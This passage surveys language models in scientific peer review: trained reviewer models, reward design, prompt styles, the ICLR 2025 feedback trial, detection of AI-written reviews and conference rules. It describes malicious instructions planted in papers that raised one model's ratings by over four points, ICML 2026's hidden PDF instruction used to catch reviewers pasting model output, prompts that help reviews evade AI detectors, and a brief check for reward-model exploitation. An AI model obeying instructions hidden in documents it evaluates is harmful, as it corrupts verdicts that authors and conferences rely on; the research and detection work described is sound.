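3. For reliability, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking looks for evidence in the paper for each comment and assigns a confidence level. Qwen then combines everything into a new overall review.

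DeepReviewer-14B is a version of Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on these examples. It learned from human reviews, but models reconstructed the reasoning it imitates, so that reasoning doesn't record how any reviewer thought.

DeepReviewer predicted human ratings more accurately than CycleReviewer, a fine-tuned model five times its size. On ICLR 2024 papers, its mean squared error was 1.31, compared with 2.49 for CycleReviewer. It also predicted 68.8% of the ICLR 2025 decisions correctly, but predicting rejection for every test paper would have been correct 68.9% of the time. The ratings did contain some information, since their rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.40, where 1 means the same order.

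DeepReviewer's three reasoning stages raised its rank correlation only from 0.326 to 0.355. It generates about 3,000 tokens when it skips them and about 14,500 when it goes through all three.

To assess the text, Zhu and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking compare pairs of reviews. On ICLR 2024 papers, it preferred DeepReviewer to OpenAI's o1 in 88% of cases and to DeepSeek-R1 in 80%. But the same Gemini model had helped write DeepReviewer's training data, so it may have favoured reviews that resembled its own. DeepReviewer's lead over o1 was smallest on technical accuracy, the criterion closest to correctness, where Gemini preferred DeepReviewer in 25% of cases, preferred o1 in 12%, and called the rest ties. The evidence for DeepReviewer therefore consists of scores and a model's preferences, and doesn't include experts' grades for its criticisms.

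Zhu and colleagues also inserted malicious instructions into papers, which tests whether a verdict depends on a paper's merits. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's average rating rose by 4.26 points and DeepReviewer's by only 0.31. The researchers credit DeepReviewer's reasoning stages for the smaller increase. A simpler explanation is that a model trained only to write reviews has become worse at following other instructions.

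### Why typical reviews teach tone

Fine-tuning on reviews raises the probability that the model gives to each word a human reviewer wrote. For one review, the training process tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ log p(word | paper, earlier words)

Training gives every word the same weight. In a 400-word review of the hospital paper, the objection that the program predicts the wrong thing might take up 20 words, or 5% of the review. Much of the rest would be phrases that recur in thousands of other reviews, which the model can learn to predict without understanding any paper. The objection occurs once, and memorising it is almost no help with the next paper.

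The loss also doesn't measure quality, so a mistaken criticism counts as much as a correct one. Human reviews contain many mistakes. Reviewers also rely on experience that appears in neither the paper nor the review, so the model is trained on their judgements without the experience behind them.

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 13,200 questions from human reviewers, already filtered for quality. The model adopted the reviewers' phrasing, but its questions improved only from 0.02 to 0.03 on the three-point scale for effort, evidence and grounding. A smaller version of DeepReviewer, with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.10. These scores come from a model that predicts expert ratings, but its errors are too small to explain the gap between the models' questions and human ones. Wu and colleagues likewise write that fine-tuning mainly teaches conventions of style and structure.

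The stock sentence that ReviewAdvisor copied in 2021 was an extreme case of this. But fine-tuning can teach more than phrasing. OpenReviewer learned to list weaknesses and strengths in nearly the same ratio as human reviewers. Its questions still scored only 0.10, so a model can learn how much reviewers usually criticise without learning what to criticise.

### PeerCheck and similarity to human reviews

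Chen and colleagues tried to make generated reviews more like human ones without training. With their *PeerCheck* prompt, they took a model through three rounds of reflection and asked for terms and reasoning typical of human reviewers. Some versions add keywords and sample sentences, or retrieved human reviews of other papers. They tested these on 480 papers with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

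The average similarity between GPT-4o's reviews and human ones rose from 0.379 to 0.645 with all the additions. The prompts also made the reviews harder for AI detectors to recognise. Neither result shows that the criticism improved, because a review can sound human and still miss the main flaw. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that similarity does not capture qualities such as new insight. In the preprint, they said the prompting improved "quality", but in the published abstract they say it improved "human similarity".

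A more informative test separated the prompt's structure from its style:

| Prompt | Specificity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15.0 | 0.56 |
| Style only | 7.2 | 0.77 |
| Structure only | 47.4 | 0.50 |

Specificity measures references to the paper's content, and faithfulness measures whether evidence supports the claims. Asking for a human style halved specificity. Asking for a structured evaluation tripled it but slightly lowered faithfulness, perhaps because specific claims are easier to get wrong. A separate check of individual claims found fewer that were unsupported with the revised prompt, so the effect on correctness is unclear.

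Chen and colleagues also had three people rate 160 reviews of 40 papers. Human reviews averaged 7.12, those from the revised prompt 6.68 and those from the plain prompt 5.37. Adding retrieved reviews to the revised prompt lowered its average to 5.90, possibly because criticisms of other papers did not fit the paper under review. In another comparison, annotators with reviewing experience most often chose the revised prompt's review as the most specific and the human review as the most faithful. People noticed an improvement, but they rated whole reviews, and nobody assessed how important each criticism was.

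### What reinforcement learning rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model no longer has to copy typical reviews, but it will learn to produce whatever the score rewards.

Sharma and colleagues used this method to train IntelliAsk, a model that writes review questions. They first collected expert ratings of 572 question-paper pairs and used the ratings to train a reward model that predicts whether a question takes effort to answer, cites evidence from the paper and is specific to it. The reward model was right 72% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-5. IntelliAsk started from Qwen3-32B, wrote several questions about each paper and received a reward of 0 to 3 for each question.

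| | Effort | Evidence | Grounding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, rated by the reward model | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| IntelliAsk, rated by the reward model | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| IntelliAsk, rated by experts | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.66 |

The total score doubled, although the use of evidence did not improve. Only the reward model rated both versions, and IntelliAsk was trained on that model's scores. The gain is probably still real, because experts gave IntelliAsk a slightly higher total than the reward model did. If IntelliAsk had merely learned to exploit the reward model, the experts' ratings should have been lower.

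Experts still preferred the questions from o3, which scored 0.80 without this training, and those from human reviewers, which scored 1.57. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the answer to a question could change the evaluation. A question about a minor parameter could earn all three points, so IntelliAsk's training doesn't directly encourage probing questions.

Other systems apply reinforcement learning to whole reviews. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, combined review quality and rating accuracy in one reward. ProReviewer has a similar reward. It loses points for invalid actions and gains them for a complete review, for technical depth and grounding according to a model judge, and for a rating close to the human average. On a scale from 1 to 10, the last part is:

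rating reward = 1 − |predicted rating − human average| / 9

If ProReviewer rates a paper 6 and the human average is 4, ProReviewer receives 0.78 out of 1, even though the two ratings could imply opposite decisions. No part of the reward measures whether a criticism is correct or decisive.

Fang and colleagues therefore also tested ProReviewer on planted logical errors, which the reward had not covered. Its reviews identified 27% of them, compared with 21% for the strongest alternative. This is better evidence of improved criticism than a judge's preference, although ProReviewer still missed most of the errors. In a human audit, 87.2% of the log entries that its reviews cited were faithful to the paper.

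The reward may not explain most of the improvement. Fang and colleagues rebuilt ReviewRL with ProReviewer's base model, training stages and rewards, and it averaged 0.49 for review quality, compared with 0.57 for ProReviewer. The main remaining difference was how ProReviewer reads and keeps its log. A 397-billion-parameter model given the same procedure as a prompt, without any of this training, scored 0.60.

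## Human reviewers working with AI feedback

A model's weak judgement would do less harm if a person did the judging. At ICLR 2025, people wrote the reviews and a model commented on them. The comments made many reviews clearer and more specific, but had no detectable effect on how many papers the conference accepted. At later conferences, some reviewers had a model write the review and submitted it as their own, so it is often unclear whether a person judged the paper at all.

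### The feedback agent at ICLR 2025

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, ran a randomised trial with 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. Their feedback agent read the paper and the finished review, without the scores, and looked for three kinds of problem:

- Vague or unjustified criticism. If a reviewer called the invented hospital paper "not novel", the agent would ask which earlier programs the reviewer had in mind.
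- Questions or criticisms that the paper already answers.
- Unprofessional remarks.

The researchers did not design the agent to suggest new criticisms. If the reviewer had missed that the hospital's program predicts the wrong thing, the agent was not supposed to point this out.

Five copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the feedback. Two wrote drafts, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or nitpicking comments, and a fifth formatted the result. Automatic tests then checked that the feedback was constructive, addressed the reviewer, added something to the reviewer's own words and had the right format. If the feedback failed twice, the reviewer received none.

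The agent also had to quote the relevant passage exactly before suggesting that a paper already answered a comment, so it rarely made that suggestion. The vast majority of its feedback concerned vague comments. It therefore did little about misinformed questions, although Ryu and colleagues found that these made up about a quarter of the questions in older ICLR reviews.

Thakkar and colleagues randomly split the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. The agent posted comments on 18,946 reviews, about an hour after each reviewer submitted. It found nothing to improve in 2,692 others, and its feedback on the remaining 829 failed the tests. Only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

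### Effects on reviews, discussions and decisions

| | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews revised | 9.4% | 26.6% of those that received feedback |
| Average increase in review length | 7 words | 21 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score before the discussion | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Average length of authors' replies | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of reviewers' answers to them | 110 words | 116 words |
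| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The first row somewhat overstates the effect, because the 26.6% leaves out reviews that the agent classified as already good enough. As a share of all reviews in the feedback group, the same revisions come to 22.4%. That is still 13 percentage points above the control group, so the feedback caused many reviewers to revise.

Reviewers who revised their reviews added an average of 80 words. Thakkar and colleagues used Claude to check which suggestions appeared in the new versions and found 12,222 out of 69,836, or 17.5%. Two AI researchers then compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so this result does not describe the average review. The revised versions were probably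 also longer, and Thakkar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a review's length strongly biased the people rating it.

Authors wrote 6% more in reply to reviewers in the feedback group. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, which is plausible, but more detailed requests also take more words to answer.

The difference in acceptance rates was not statistically significant. With this many papers, the true effect could be anything from about zero to an increase of three percentage points. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar call the result consistent with the agent's purpose, which was to improve the discussion, not to argue for or against papers. But the feedback could have changed decisions without changing the acceptance rate, by helping some good papers in and keeping the same number of weak ones out. To find out, researchers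 would need an independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance.

### Clearer criticism and better judgement

In one of the revisions that Thakkar and colleagues published, a reviewer had first complained that a paper's theorems needed a strong assumption. The agent asked why that was a problem, and the reviewer rewrote the comment to cite two earlier works that go beyond the assumption. The agent's question led to a much better supported comment, but the knowledge in it came from the reviewer.

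Another reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama. The agent pointed out that the paper already had results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead. The feedback corrected a mistake, but the reviewer didn't explain why the extra experiment mattered.

In a third case, the reviewer objected that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The agent offered a sample question about how the method might work for other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted it into the review word for word. Authors could easily answer that question without affecting anyone's evaluation of the paper, so it is not probing. The case also shows that a reviewer can copy a model's wording even when the model is only meant to comment.

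The measured gains were therefore in clarity and specificity. Nobody tested whether the revised criticisms were more often correct, or whether reviewers got better at telling serious problems from minor ones.

Reviewers' own accounts are consistent with this. For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people who had received the feedback and interviewed nine of them. Of the 19 who described their revisions, nine had added explanations or examples, six had made their wording clearer and five had given the authors more concrete advice. One wrote, "Some language changes, but not my decisions". The sample is small, and the respondents were probably more engaged than most reviewers, since 57% said they had revised their reviews, about twice the rate in the trial.

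More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. They may have written better reviews to begin with or been less willing to take advice from a model. The correlation was weak (−0.30) and was the only significant one among several that Chen and colleagues tested, so it could also be due to chance.

Many participants found the feedback too general, because it dealt with how they expressed judgements they had already made. They wanted help with harder parts of the job. One suggested a tool that would trace citations to check whether a paper recycles ideas from 10 or 20 years ago. Models that review alone often fail to judge novelty, so it makes sense for the tool to find the earlier papers and the reviewer to decide whether they make the new one redundant.

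### Reviews that a model writes and a person submits

In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) estimated that models wrote 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews. Emi's company, Pangram, sells the detector used for the estimate. The detector classified 15,899 reviews as fully generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. As a check, Emi ran it on human reviews from ICLR 2022, and it classified none as fully generated.

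Authors' suspicions mostly matched the detector's results. Baumann and colleagues found that, of 58 reviews that authors had publicly accused of being AI-generated, Pangram classified 86.2% as fully generated and only 3.4% as fully human. However, some of these authors may have looked up Pangram's public results before complaining.

The 2022 check cannot show how the detector treats reviews in which a model has rewritten a person's own criticisms, because hardly anyone was using models that way in 2022. These reviews matter most here because the judgement in them is still human. Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) try to identify them in *Sem-Detect* by examining a review's ideas as well as its wording.

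Their method relies on the tendency of models to make the same points about a paper. It splits a review into single claims and compares each one with the claims in three generated reviews of the same paper. For each claim, it calculates:

similarity = highest cosine similarity to any claim in the three generated reviews

If most of the claims have close matches, a model probably supplied the ideas. In a review of the hospital paper, a request to test the program at more hospitals would probably have a match, but a doctor's remark about how that ward decides whom to send home probably would not. A classifier combines these similarities with statistics about the wording and labels the review as human, human but polished by a model, or fully generated. In tests, it misclassified fewer than 3.5% of the polished human reviews as fully generated.

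On a sample of ICLR 2026 reviews, this method classified 5% as fully AI-generated, compared with 24% for Pangram's detector. If Duarte and colleagues are right, most of the reviews that Pangram flags contain criticisms that a person thought of. But their method will classify a person's review as generated if it makes only obvious points, and it may miss a generated review if it came from a newer model with an unusual prompt.

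Reviewers also use models in ways the training data does not cover. For that data, Duarte and colleagues told models to preserve every judgement in the human review and add nothing. A reviewer who types in three complaints and lets a model add seven more does not fit any of the three groups. It is therefore clear that many reviewers used models to write, but not how many let a model judge the paper for them.

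### Higher scores in AI-assisted reviews

Emi also found that the more AI involvement a review had, the higher the score it gave. Emi argues that reviewers must be handing over their judgement too, because average scores would have been the same if models had only reworded people's opinions. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites an earlier study of ICLR 2024 by Russo Latona and colleagues, who estimated that at least 15.8% of reviews were AI-assisted and found that these often gave higher scores than human ones. Yuan and colleagues add that this may have affected decisions on papers close to the acceptance threshold.

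Emi's conclusion does not necessarily follow, because reviewers were not randomly assigned to use AI. Those who use it may be less experienced or more generous, in which case they would have given higher scores anyway.

The AI-generated reviews that people submitted to ICLR 2026 were only slightly more generous than human ones, while the models that Baumann and colleagues ran without human involvement inflated scores much more. This difference also suggests that many people did not simply copy a model's score, though some may have used stricter models or prompts.

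The scores in AI-generated reviews also predicted the conference's decisions better than they first appeared to. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the AUC for AI scores was 0.11 below that for human scores overall, but only 0.05 below (0.751 versus 0.798) for the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind. Much of the overall gap therefore seems to come from averaging fewer AI scores per paper. The rest is consistent with somewhat weaker judgement, although area chairs may also have given less weight to reviews they suspected a model had written.

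### How conferences enforce their rules

ICLR 2026 allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. In November 2025, after complaints about generated reviews, ICLR warned that reviewers who posted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected.

ICLR ran two detectors on every 2026 review and told the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of each paper, when both classified a review as entirely generated. The area chairs treated this as one possible sign of low quality. According to *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, the organisers did not penalise model use in itself because they did not want to punish reviewers who had help with the writing but made reasonable judgements. This approach targets the right problem, but it leaves the difficult part to the area chair, who has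 to know the paper well to recognise a fluent review that misses the paper's main flaw.

ICML 2026 used a stricter rule that was easier to enforce. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the conference's two policies. Policy A banned language models completely, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. No reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A.

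To catch violations, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that a model could read but a person would not normally see. The instruction was to include in the review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. A person then checked every review that contained the phrases. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 1 in 10,000.

The ICML organisers found 795 violations by 506 reviewers. Each paper submitted to ICML must have a nominated reviewer, and the organisers rejected the 497 papers whose nominated reviewer broke the rule, about 2% of all submissions.

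The 795 violations are about 1% of all reviews, but that is a poor estimate of the share of reviewers who had a model do the work. The total includes reviews under Policy B, which allowed some use. The trick was also public knowledge for most of the review period, and it mainly catches people who upload the PDF and paste the output into the form. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not judge the quality of the reviews they removed. A strict ban is simple to check, but it treats a careful reviewer who broke the rule the same as one who never read the paper.

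Many other organisers let reviewers use AI for wording but not for judgement. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* surveyed the rules of 63 AI conferences and 48 medical journals in May 2026. About half of the conferences allowed some use of AI, mainly for help with language, and 21% banned it, compared with 58% of the medical journals. Most of the journals that allowed some use prohibited reviewers from uploading the manuscript, which rules out most help with evaluating a paper's content.

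### Do reviewers correct a model or follow it?

Having a person in charge helps only if that person notices when the model is wrong. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people sometimes relied too heavily on automated advice and sometimes rejected accurate advice.

Evidence from real conferences shows people disregarding AI feedback more often than deferring to it. Nearly three quarters of the reviewers who received feedback at ICLR 2025 did not revise their reviews, and only about 14% of the AAAI-26 committee members surveyed by Biswas and colleagues reported that an AI review had changed their evaluation. But in both cases people could compare the model's assessment with their own or with other human reviews, which a reviewer who starts from a generated draft may not be able to do.

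The ICLR trial also cannot show whether reviewers accept bad advice, because nobody deliberately included any. A direct test would give reviewers a generated evaluation that contains some false criticisms and omits a serious flaw. Researchers could then measure how many of the errors these reviewers correct and how often they find the flaw, and compare the results with those of people who review the same paper alone.

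### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

NeurIPS designed an experiment for its 2026 conference in which reviewers can consult a model while they work. For each paper, the organisers randomly assign a participating reviewer to one of three conditions:

1. The reviewer works without a model.
2. The reviewer can talk to a model through the reviewing website, with little guidance on how to use it.
3. The reviewer can talk to the model with more structured guidance.

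Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition each was written under. Both reviewers and authors have to consent, and the organisers record all messages between reviewers and the model. NeurIPS keeps this experiment separate from a Google tool that gives authors private feedback on their papers.

Because assignment is separate for each paper, the same person can review some papers with the model's help and others without it. This makes it easier to separate the model's effect from differences between reviewers. But a reviewer who picks up a useful line of questioning from the model may apply it to the next paper, which would make the conditions look more alike.

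The conversation records could be more informative than the area chairs' ratings. An area chair may prefer a longer, clearer review without noticing that it misses a flaw. The records can show whether the reviewer or the model first raised the criticism that decided the verdict, and what the reviewer did when the model was wrong.

### Helping reviewers or training them

The ICLR trial and the NeurIPS experiment introduce the model at different stages of reviewing. At ICLR 2025, the model commented only after the reviewer had finished, so it could not influence the reviewer's first impression, but it could do little more than improve the wording. At NeurIPS 2026, the reviewer can use the model while still forming an opinion. The model could help with what reviewers find hardest, such as understanding an unfamiliar method, but it could also steer them towards the same criticisms that models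 give every reviewer.

Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position on LLM-Assisted Peer Review* that models should train and advise reviewers instead of writing reviews. They want reviews to be accurate about the paper, clear, fair and constructive, and to give each criticism weight in proportion to its importance. In their proposed training, reviewers first practice telling good reviews from bad ones, then repair deliberately flawed drafts, and finally write a complete review that the model comments on. During real reviewing, a second system would check finished drafts, much as the ICLR agent did.

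Yun and colleagues acknowledge that inexperienced reviewers might accept a model's suggestions uncritically and lose skills over time, and that reviews might become more alike. Their main safeguards are that reviewers can ignore the suggestions and that the system is meant to teach. But reviewers who are free to ignore advice can still accept it uncritically, as did the one who pasted in the ICLR agent's question.

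Proportion would be the hardest principle for a model to teach. The models that Kim and colleagues tested as judges often disagreed with scientists about which criticisms were significant. As a mentor, such a model could teach new reviewers to support their criticisms and point to specific passages, but it might also pass on its own way of weighing them. Researchers could test the proposal by asking trained and untrained reviewers to assess papers with planted flaws of varying severity, without AI help. That would show whether the training had improved the reviewers' own judgement.
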